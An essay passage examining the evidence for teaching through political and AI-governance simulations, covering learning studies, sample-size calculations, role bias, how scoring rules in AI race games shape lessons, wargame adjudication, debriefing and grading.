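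Clark and Scherpereel (2023), in *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, used comparison groups to study the Mid-Atlantic European Union Simulation, a three-day event in Washington where about 150 students play European politicians they have researched for weeks. Over four years, students at six participating institutions answered ten true-or-false questions about the EU at the start of the semester and again near the end.

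| Group | Students | Score at start | Score at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU course and simulation | 86 | 6.29 | 7.31 | 1.02 |
| EU course only | 35 | 6.11 | 7.34 | 1.23 |
| Simulation only | 18 | 6.61 | 7.33 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 11 | 4.82 | 6.45 | 1.63 |

The simulation's participants improved by about one point, a statistically significant gain. This proves little because, as the table shows, students who took only the course improved slightly more, and the 11 who did neither improved most. That last group started at the level of random guessing, which would score 5 on such a test, so it had plenty of room to improve. With only 11 students, its gain mostly shows how much scores can change on their own.

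The same survey asked students to rate their own skills, and the results are discouraging for teaching negotiation through simulations. Among all the simulation's participants, the average rating for negotiating ability rose from 3.63 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, which was not significant. Among students who had only taken the course, it rose from 3.60 to 3.89. Self-ratings are a crude measure, and three days of bargaining may lower students' ratings by showing them how hard negotiation is.

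Earlier comparisons had similar results. In Matthew Krain and Jeffrey Lantis's 2006 study of a simulation called the Global Problems Summit, players gained about as much factual knowledge as students in lecture courses, according to Clark and Scherpereel. Krain and Lantis, who use simulations in their own teaching, complained that very few studies confirmed their "experiences (and convictions)". Equal gains may be enough for a teacher who values the bargaining practice, provided the simulation takes no more time than the lectures.

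The clearest result in favour of simulations comes from *Disentangling Perception and Performance*, a three-year study by Shanks at the University of Kansas. Some sections of an introductory international relations course, 244 students in all, used simulations, while other sections held debates and discussions. The simulation sections did better on weekly quizzes and the final exam, and both strong and weak students benefited. This is a demanding comparison, because debates also get students talking and the exam came well after much of the play. However, all students in a section were taught the same way, so other differences between the sections could account for part of the gap.

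Defenders of simulations reasonably reply that the disappointing results may come from exams that test the wrong things. *Going beyond the Existing Consensus*, an article on games in international relations teaching, attributes Raymond's early result to a mismatch with the aims of the course, because someone other than the instructor had run the simulation. (It calls the exercise a Model UN, though Raymond describes a Middle East crisis.) An exam on the vocabulary of international relations theory won't measure what a student has learned about when to walk out of a negotiation. But an exam rewritten to cover the simulation would favour the students who played it, because they have practised for it. A fair test would use material new to both groups, such as a draft agreement with a hidden weakness that students must find and explain.

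Teachers also find it difficult to experiment on students when grades are at stake. Eric Cox, a political scientist at Texas Christian University, tested Statecraft in a classroom experiment. He raised the simulation class's exam marks on a curve because he could not rule out that the game had lowered them, and he waited more than two years for full data on students' grade averages. A researcher can curve the grades and still analyse the raw scores, but it is simpler to let all the students play, half of them before the test and half after.

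Students may learn more by writing a simulation than by playing one. Daniel Druckman and Noam Ebner tested this in experiments in Israel and Australia, published in 2008. Students who designed a negotiation exercise understood and remembered the concepts, and the connections between them, better than students who played one. To write a role brief for an American chip negotiator, a student has to decide what the negotiator wants, what the other side wants, and why a deal is possible but difficult, whereas a player is given all of this. An instructor short of class time could ask students to write a points sheet for a new delegation as homework.

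### Attitudes, and what people do months later

Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that the World Climate simulation increased participants' sense of urgency by 0.38 standard deviations, their hope by 0.20 and their intention to act by 0.28. A standard deviation measures the ordinary spread of people's scores. The gains in knowledge were between 0.27 and 0.35. The third of participants who felt the least urgency at the start gained 0.86, while those who felt the most did not gain.

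Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the second result to a ceiling effect, since people who are already very worried cannot score much higher. That is true, but regression to the mean probably contributes too. When a questionnaire is imprecise, some of the lowest scorers will score higher the second time because part of their low score was chance. The highest scorers will tend to score lower for the same reason, and here their average urgency did fall slightly. Only a control group could show how much of the 0.86 would have happened without the simulation.

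In the same study, participants whose sense of urgency and hope grew were more likely to intend to act and to want to learn more, while gains in knowledge had no significant link with either. If that carried over to AI, a game that frightened students about superintelligence would motivate them more than one that taught them how inspections work. But participants gave all these answers in one sitting, so those who left in an enthusiastic mood may have given higher ratings throughout.

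Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as others did. This is encouraging for a subject that divides students politically, but the group included only about 160 people.

Clark and Scherpereel asked instead whether students' attitudes moved towards those of the politician they had played. Students rated their support for the EU before and after the simulation. The average hardly changed, from 4.90 to 4.81, but individual students moved by an average of 1.46 points in one direction or the other. This movement may not reflect real changes of opinion, because a measure that counts movement in any direction will be above zero even if students have no firm opinion and tick a different box each time.

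In their 2015 review of political simulations, Michael Baranowski and Kimberly Weir considered only knowledge that a test can measure. According to Clark and Scherpereel, they excluded attitudes because students can change their minds without learning much. This matters for AI exercises because some designers want players to come away more worried about catastrophe. A survey that found more worry would show that the game had persuaded players, but a game based on a false forecast could persuade them equally well.

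There is almost no evidence on later behaviour. World Climate participants filled in the second survey between a few minutes and several days after the session, and it asked what they intended to do. Rooney-Varga and colleagues say that future work should find out whether people follow through. Clark and Scherpereel surveyed players within two weeks of the event. They point out that the benefits of a simulation may take time to appear, so an early test could just as easily understate them as pick up a passing mood. As a simple follow-up, an instructor could send both groups a news report about a new agreement six months after a treaty exercise and ask for a paragraph on whether the agreement will hold, without mentioning the exercise.

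### Why one seminar cannot settle it

A teacher with 24 students might decide to find out, by having 12 play an AI treaty exercise while 12 discuss the same readings. This is a sound design, but it is far too small. Let δ be the true difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The number of students needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A reasonable guess for δ is 0.3, about the average of the six World Climate gains. This gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 students per group.

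| Students per group | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 | Smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1.14 |
| 25 | 18% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.40 |
| 175 | 80% | 0.30 |

With 12 students per group, the teacher would miss a real benefit about nine times in ten. When the teacher did detect it, the result would be exaggerated, because a gap has to be at least 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and that is nearly three times the true benefit. If only such results are published, readers will overestimate the effect of simulations.

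Given this calculation, the findings of no significant difference described above do not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Clark and Scherpereel compared 86 students who took the course and the simulation with 35 who took only the course. Groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so a smaller but still worthwhile benefit could have gone undetected. Raymond's classes were smaller still. His similar result for grades is compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest loss.

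Even 175 students per group may be too few. The World Climate figures compare participants before and after the simulation, and the simulation's advantage over a good seminar is likely to be smaller than those gains. If it is 0.2 standard deviations, each group needs 392 students.

Students in one game also share a facilitator, a set of personalities and an ending, so their results are not independent. In Clark and Scherpereel's study, for example, interest in the EU rose over the semester when they left out the 2018 students, but fell slightly across all four years together. Something had evidently gone wrong with the 2018 event. Statisticians allow for shared experience by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If classes have 25 students and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is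 2.2, so a group that would otherwise need 175 students needs 385, or 16 classes.

Researchers can reduce the number of students they need by testing everyone beforehand. If scores on the first test correlate at 0.7 with scores on the last, adjusting for them removes about half the variation and reduces the number from 175 to about 90, before allowing for shared classes. AI governance is a small subject, so finding that many students would still take several universities. The instructors would have to agree on the same exercise, alternative lesson and test, and someone who did not know which students had played would have to mark the answers.

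A trial on that scale is feasible. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers AI tools that instructors made for their own classes, which shows that teachers at many universities can cooperate on a randomized comparison without all teaching the same lesson. In eight classes, students dealt with simulated people, including a demanding executive and a sceptical investment analyst. Software played those parts, so the result does not show what students learn by bargaining with one another.

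### Role-players as forecasters

Some researchers use role-play to predict what the parties to a real conflict will do, which is a separate purpose from teaching the players. Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong recommend a method called simulated interaction. Each player gets a description of a real conflict, disguised so that nobody recognises it, and takes the role of one of the people involved. The players meet and negotiate as they think those people would, and the decision they reach is the forecast.

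*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reported how accurately people forecast decisions in nine conflicts whose outcomes the researchers knew, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Students who only thought hard about each party's point of view were right 33% of the time. Postgraduates at a naval college, whom the study treated as experts, were right 31% of the time using the same method. When groups of students played the parties and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. In earlier work, people who forecast without either method had also done little better than chance.

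A likely explanation is that each party's best move depends on what the others do, and one person cannot work through several rounds of reactions alone. Players produce these reactions without trying. One makes an offer, another takes offence, and the group reaches an outcome that none of them would have predicted. This supports Parson's view that role-play is useful when outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.

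The result gives some reason to take seriously the patterns that recur in the AI governance game Intelligence Rising, such as governments negotiating too late. But the evidence is limited, because the studies covered only nine conflicts and the method was wrong two times in five. Players in those studies chose among a few possible outcomes of an ordinary dispute, and no rulebook or dice decided what happened next. Designers of an AI game also have to guess what the technology will do, and nobody can yet check the game's endings against real events.

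A class can still test the principle on itself. Before a negotiation begins, each student predicts in writing what the final agreement will contain and who will refuse to sign. If most of the predictions are wrong, students have seen that they could not foresee the result from the role briefs alone, which is one of the things these exercises are said to teach. The instructor can also collect the results each year at no cost, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the game.

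### How a role changes the reading of the facts

An assigned role also affects how people read evidence. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer showed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), using a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of students read the same case file, one representing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle before legal costs used up their money.

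Some pairs of students learned which side they would represent before reading the case file, and others learned afterwards. In the first group, students representing the motorcyclist guessed an award about $18,600 higher than their opponents did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. In the second group, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. All the students had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the difference came from reading the file as an advocate.

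In a later experiment with the same case, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked the students to list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining. Failures to settle dropped from 35% to 4%.

This bias makes one of the better results for role-play harder to interpret. Clark and Scherpereel cite a study by William Stover in which students who thought an Arab-majority state too aggressive judged it less harshly after playing its prime minister. They count this as empathy, and it may be, but students playing the role also interpret events as the prime minister's advocate would, as Babcock's students did for the motorcyclist. One way to tell empathy from this bias is to ask players to describe the position of a party they did not play and have someone who played that party mark the answer.

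Role bias could also prevent a deal on chips and inspections even if nobody bluffs. In that example, full chip access in return for inspections is worth 6q − 3 points to the United States, where q is the share of inspections that works. Suppose both delegations read the same intelligence report on hidden data centres, and the Americans conclude that q is 40% while the Chinese conclude that it is 60%. The Americans expect to lose 0.6 points and refuse. The Chinese think the Americans would gain 0.6 points, so they take the refusal for a tactic. An instructor can check for this bias by asking each student for a private estimate of q before the talks. The instructor can also repeat the Texas experiment by giving half the pairs the report before they know which country they represent.

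## How the rules and the debrief shape the lesson

Even students who learn what an exercise teaches can learn something false, because the lesson may come from a rule the designer made up. The table compares the main exercises on the features most relevant to this problem. Janzwood's fossil fuel treaty exercise is the example of a negotiation run within a single course.

| Exercise | Roles | Length | Who adjudicates | How play ends | Intended lesson | Evidence of learning |
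|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simuvaction on AI | Government leaders, lobbyists, journalists | Nearly 11 weeks, including a week abroad | Nobody | Vote on recommendations | Drafting and negotiating for a country | Testimonials |
| Treaty in a single course | More than 35 delegations | Two 80-minute classes | Nobody | Roll-call vote on a treaty | Balancing states' interests in a binding text | Teacher's impressions |
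| Intelligence Rising | Two governments, two companies | About four and a half hours | Facilitator, with dice | A team wins, everyone loses, or time runs out | Risks of a race to advanced AI | Facilitators' impressions |
| Age of Intelligence | Five nations and companies, press, an activist | Three to four hours | Six Controls, with dice | Master Control stops play | Awareness of global issues and AI ethics | Questionnaire after play |
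| AI Futures exercise | US government, AI company, China, public, the AIs | Four hours | Facilitator, with dice | Time runs out, usually after superintelligence | How superintelligence might arrive | Players' own accounts |
| Day After AGI | One US government committee | Two hours | Nobody; RAND writes both turns beforehand | Committee settles its advice | Preparing for AI crises | None, since RAND did not measure it |

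None of the six has controlled evidence behind it. They end in different ways, and what players report afterwards matches the ending. Students who finish with a vote talk about coalitions and compromise, players whose game can end with a dangerous AI talk about races, and RAND's committees talk about plans the government lacks. Some match is expected, because designers choose endings that suit their aims. But a game that rewards the first to finish is poor evidence that real states would race.

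### One scoring rule, two conclusions

An invented example shows how much a single rule can matter. A leading laboratory can deploy a powerful AI now, with a 50% chance that it is safe, or spend a turn on more safety work, which raises the chance to 80%. If it waits, a rival has a 50% chance of deploying first, and the rival's system also has a 50% chance of being safe. The leader scores 10 for winning safely, 0 for a catastrophe and R if the rival wins safely.

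Deploying now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 for the leader's own win plus 0.5 × 0.5 × R for the rival's, or 4 + 0.25R. Waiting is therefore better when R is above 4.

If only the winner scores, R is 0, waiting is worth 4 points, and a sensible leader deploys. If the designer instead gives the leader 6 points for a rival's safe win, waiting is worth 5.5 and the same leader waits. The technology, the players and the odds are the same in both versions, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if the leader deploys and a 35% chance if it waits.

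If only the winner scores, a player gets the same score when a rival wins safely as when an AI destroys the world. Some governments might come close to valuing those outcomes equally, but a designer who writes this rule, however neutral it sounds, has already answered one of the main questions the class should be arguing about.

Verification affects the result by changing the risk that the rival deploys first. If r is that risk, waiting is worth 8(1 − r) + 0.5rR, while deploying is still worth 5.

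| Risk that the rival deploys first | Waiting, R = 0 | Waiting, R = 6 | Leader's better choice | Chance of catastrophe if the leader waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 4.0 | Deploy under either rule | 44% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.5 | Deploy if R = 0, wait if R = 6 | 35% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 7.0 | Wait under either rule | 26% |

If the leader scores nothing for a rival's safe win (R = 0), it should wait when the risk is below 37.5%. If R is 6, it should wait when the risk is below 60%. The choice between these scoring rules therefore changes the leader's best move only when the risk is between 37.5% and 60%. If inspections cut the risk to 20%, the leader should wait under either rule. A designer who picks 50% because it is a round number makes the leader's best move depend on the scoring rule.

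The risk of running out of class time can also cancel out a rule meant to reward patience. Suppose that R is 6, but there is a 10% chance that the lesson ends before the next turn, and that an unfinished game scores 0. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, slightly less than deploying.

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes the same effect in military games. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, writes that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders. One reason is that a game has a set end point or victory conditions, so players don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. Another is that no lives are at stake, and no subordinates protest when a player puts them in danger. In Cold War games, American players often lost amphibious groups because they had left them in exposed positions.

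Intelligence Rising does not assign points to a rival's victory, so players decide for themselves how bad it would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly, but not explicitly, zero-sum. In the published session, the American player who broke the treaty acted as if R were close to 0, but the player's later regret implies an R well above 0.

The facilitators' experience suggests that guaranteeing the loser's autonomy might raise R in a real race. They found that the side about to lose often felt justified in attacking, because nothing guaranteed its independence once the other side had deployed. They came to think that the best outcomes often require an agreement protecting the autonomy of both kinds of government. But the winner has to keep that promise after it has won, when the loser has little power left to enforce it. The facilitators think this would take safeguards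 inside the AI systems, with inspectors to confirm that the developers had put them there. Students who propose such a guarantee should therefore have to say who would check it, and when.

### Do the games teach the race their designers assumed?

Critics can make a fairly strong case that the rules shape the lesson, since Intelligence Rising builds in slow governments and the AI Futures exercise uses its designers' own timetable. CSER also wants to use Intelligence Rising to study how players think about such futures. That conflicts with its aim of making the risks feel more plausible, because a facilitator who makes the danger more vivid also changes the behaviour the researcher wants to observe.

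Military wargamers have long known about this problem. Rubel describes the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, in which American players had to act very quickly at the start of a conflict to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of game staff played the national leadership and, under pressure from the directors, made fast, aggressive decisions that let the players strike first and win easily. The report on the game credited the victory to the speed of networked command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the simulated leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

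Repeating a game does not solve the problem. Rubel criticises a military organisation for giving a finding more weight the more often it came up in different wargames, since the same senior experts tended to attend one game after another and make the same comments. Umpires' aims also differ between games. In Rubel's example, two games each ended with the loss of several ships of one type. One game was testing the ships' defences, while in the other the umpires sank the ships to see how a headquarters would handle the reports.

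The argument applies to the recurring patterns in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise. If an outcome keeps recurring under one set of rules and a few like-minded facilitators, those rules reliably produce it when those people run the game. A different team with different rules would have to find the same pattern before anyone could treat it as evidence about governments. Rubel thinks several games can still add to one another if each contributes something different, such as a flaw in a plan or a shortage that nobody had noticed. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, similarly recommends using wargames to learn rather than to prove things.

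Still, players do not simply absorb what the designers believe. No rule in Intelligence Rising requires the Chinese government and company to act as one, yet they usually do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players objected to a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to take control of everything. The facilitators suspect that these players lacked imagination, and point to the East India Company, which dominated much of its world in the 1700s. They may be right, but the players were judging the scenario for themselves. After one participant asked for a better treatment of computing power, the designers added a mechanism for it.

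An assumption in a game's rules can be correct. Governments often regulate new technologies late, as the designers point out with the examples of cars and social media. But students may leave thinking that the game has confirmed the assumption.

### Rules on paper and rules in the facilitator's head

Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, which follow fixed rules and tables, from freely assessed ones, in which umpires decide what happens. If a rigid game's rules represent reality well, its outcome is meaningful and an analyst can trace it back to its causes. In a free game, the umpires may need a certain situation to arise for the exercise to meet its objectives, so they work backwards and decide what must have happened to produce it. Rubel thinks free games can reveal relationships and defects in plans but cannot show who would win. Most AI governance exercises that have a referee are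 closer to the free kind.

Learning strict rules can distract students from the subject a game is meant to teach. Thomas Spahr and two colleagues had this problem with earlier versions of their teaching game about a war over Taiwan, according to their September 2025 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Their new game, Pacific Strategy, relies on instructors' judgement, as some nineteenth-century Prussian wargames did, and uses a language model to work out the details. They call the results "universally positive", but they report no test of what students learned.

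Their account also shows how an assumption can enter a free game unnoticed. In the first trial, the instructors did not tell the model how to judge the students' plans, and it judged them on how they balanced risk and decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they used allies. The instructors observe that these criteria broadly matched the college's curriculum, which is unsurprising because they had loaded the course material into the model and told it to prioritize that material. Students who planned as the course had taught them to may have done better for that reason alone. The instructors also adjusted some outcomes on purpose, for instance to make students devote resources to recovering a disabled ship.

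Students can read a rigid rule and object to it. To let them challenge free adjudication in the same way, a facilitator should keep a log with one line for each important ruling and the reason for it, such as "treaty delayed a turn: Senate opposition likely". The Army War College paper also recommends agreeing beforehand on facts that will matter repeatedly, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. In an AI exercise, these could include how long it takes to build a data centre or copy a stolen model.

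### What a debrief can expose

The usual reply to this criticism is that the debrief corrects the problem, because the facilitator reveals the assumptions and the class discusses them. Many specialists put great weight on this stage, and Crookall and Promduangsri (2018) argue in *Learning from geoscience games through debriefing* that the significant learning from a game takes place in the debrief. Markulis and Strang (2003), in *A Brief on Debriefing*, found about 194 articles that mentioned debriefing in the proceedings of a business simulation association, but only about 26 did more than say that an exercise needs a debrief. They found hardly any research on whether debriefing improves learning, and wondered whether it might mainly give the teacher a sense of control.

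That review is more than twenty years old, but it gives a good reason not to accept "we cover that in the debrief" as an answer on its own. A dispute about Statecraft, the online game that Raymond and Cox used in their courses, shows why. Gustavo Carvalho, a teaching assistant at Toronto, surveyed an introductory class that had played it and concluded that it had little to offer as a teaching tool. The title of his article begins "Virtual Worlds Can Be Dangerous" (University of Toronto, 2013). According to *How Dangerous Are Virtual Worlds Really?*, a research note on the debate, the game's creator, Jonathan Keller, answered that Carvalho's class had not used it properly and that this had biased the results. He may have been right, but unless a designer says in advance what proper use involves, the designer can blame any bad result on the teacher. The same problem arises when an exercise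 depends on a good debrief that nobody has described.

Linda Lederman, a leading writer on debriefing, divides it into three phases, in which players reconstruct and analyse what happened, consider what it meant to them personally, and then apply it more widely. Barbara Steinwachs, a training consultant, uses description, analysis and application. In both schemes, as Markulis and Strang summarise them, the last phase moves from the game to the world, and neither has a separate step for questioning the game itself. That step should come just before the last phase. Otherwise, a class that has watched two laboratories race will discuss why laboratories race without first asking whether the game's rules produced the result.

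Lederman also warns against telling participants that they learned what the debriefer wanted them to learn. The aim is to find out what they did learn, and why. This is hard for facilitators who designed the game and believe its message, as in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise. Rubel gives an example of what such people can miss. When Japanese naval staff rehearsed the attack on Midway in 1942, somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was raiding the island. The plan depended on surprise, and there was no time to write another, so the staff seem to have ignored the question. They did not even add more searches in that direction.

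A debrief can expose an assumption in the rules only if someone in the room knows about it and is willing to discuss it. Even then, the best way to show participants that a rule mattered is to play again with only that rule changed, because seeing the result change is more convincing than being told that the rule mattered.

### Planning the exercise around one question

The instructor should first choose one aim and phrase it as something a student could get wrong, such as "explain when a leading laboratory gains by waiting". The aim determines what to leave out. For this one, the instructor can drop elections and chip factories but must keep a rival, a safety check and some way of finding out what the rival is doing. Rubel recommends making a game as realistic as possible without adding details that obscure its subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise think the field could use narrower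 games than their own.

Role briefs should give a source for each important claim and label whatever the instructor invented. If the brief for China's delegation says that legal access to American chips matters greatly to Beijing, students should be able to see whether this comes from a government document, a newspaper or the instructor, so that they can challenge it with evidence. Mixing students from different fields within each team also helps. In Intelligence Rising, players with a technical background tended to concentrate on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets.

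Army War College students spend a day designing a strategy, write a paper on military options and plan an invasion of Taiwan from the Chinese side before they play the game. A policy course can manage a smaller version, in which each student writes a page on what the rival wants. The college's game runs for five turns over about three days and ends with a discussion. Most courses have less time and need fewer turns, and it is better to play three turns and debrief properly than to play six and run out of time for the debrief.

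*Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a December 2017 report, recommends an independent board to review a game's objectives, assumptions, scenario and adjudication. It also advises against letting sponsors adjudicate and suggests that they play the opposing side instead. At a university, one person is often sponsor, designer and referee. A colleague who disagrees with the instructor about AI could review the rules beforehand and referee the second run, while the instructor plays on the rival's team. *Wargame Pathologies*, a study that Rubel sponsored, suggests a useful way to review the rules, which is to ask how each element of the game could fail.

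### Two classes, with one rule changed

Two 80-minute classes are enough for a short exercise:

| Class | Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Rules and last questions about the role briefs |
| First | 60 | Three turns of play |
| First | 10 | Each student writes down the most important decision and its reason |
| Second | 25 | Teams reveal hidden moves, and the class reconstructs events |
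| Second | 25 | Teams replay the decisive turn with one rule changed |
| Second | 30 | The class discusses what changed, and then what applies to real governments |

The students write before anyone speaks, so the instructor learns what they thought before the discussion influenced them. In the second class they replay only the decisive turn, from the position the teams had reached, because a full second game would take too long and would probably go differently for many reasons. Changing a single rule makes it easier to see its effect.

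Practice could still explain part of the difference, because players understand the game better the second time. The invented deployment game is short enough for an instructor to control for this by varying the order. With 24 students, the instructor can form eight groups of three, each playing the leading laboratory. Four groups start with R = 0 and four with R = 6, and then they swap. Each group writes down its choice before rolling any dice, so that luck does not affect the comparison.

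If the groups mostly deploy when R is 0 and wait when it is 6, whichever version they played first, the scoring explains the difference. Some groups will probably wait even when deploying scores more. They may say they refuse to take a 50% risk of catastrophe for one extra point. This is the best moment in the exercise, because their choice did not come from the scoring. The instructor can then ask whether the head of a real laboratory could make the same choice, and what the board or the government would say.

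In a longer game, Rubel's advice is to trace each event to the player decisions and umpire rulings that produced it. The class can do this on the board, and then choose which rule to change. The events in this example are invented:

| Event in the first run | What seems to have produced it | A test for the second run |
|---|---|---|
| China's company told its government everything | The players' own choice, though they shared a table | Seat the two teams apart |
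| The United States ignored a rumour about a secret project | It had already used both its actions | Allow a third action |
| Both sides broke the treaty on the last turn | A choice made easier by knowing when the game would end | Let a die decide after each turn whether play continues |
| The runner-up stole the leading model | A lucky roll | Repeat the roll ten times and count the successes |

Useful debrief questions follow the same order. The instructor first asks participants what they did that the rules neither required nor rewarded, and what they wanted to do that the rules prevented. The next question is which ruling they would have appealed, and what would have happened if they had won. Only then should the instructor ask which parts of the story might also occur in Washington or Beijing, and what evidence from outside the game supports their answer.

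Dice can mislead a class because people like to find reasons for a surprising result. Rubel recalls a board game in which a small fleet destroyed a larger one through five lucky rolls in a row, a run with odds of roughly three in ten thousand. One of the losing players complained that it was a dice game and not a test of capabilities. In an AI exercise, a class might spend half the debrief explaining the failure of a safety programme that had an 80% chance of success and was simply unlucky.

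### Grading the analysis

Marks are a scoring rule too. If the winning team gets the best marks, the instructor has set R to 0, whatever the game's own rules are. Grading performance is also hard to defend. Kissane, in *Simulating Statecraft*, did not know how to explain to two students why their marks differed by three points. He tried a marking scheme, but it was too rigid. He then added written work during the negotiation, but it took away from the arguments that made the exercise worth watching.

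The writing should therefore come afterwards, as it did in Janzwood's course. A suitable assignment gives students the log of rulings and the results of both runs. It asks them to explain one event, describe what would have happened under a different rule, and use evidence from outside the game to judge whether the actual rule resembles anything in the real world.

Markulis and Strang suggest setting goals for a debrief with Benjamin Bloom's taxonomy of educational objectives, which runs from remembering facts to judging them against a standard. The taxonomy also works well for marking. A student who retells the game accurately has shown knowledge and comprehension and should pass. A student who uses the second run as evidence that the treaty failed because players knew which turn was last has analysed the game. The best essays will evaluate the rule that players know the last turn in advance,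 for example by arguing that real laboratories also face something like a final turn when their money is about to run out. A student whose team did badly in the game can write such an essay as well as anyone.
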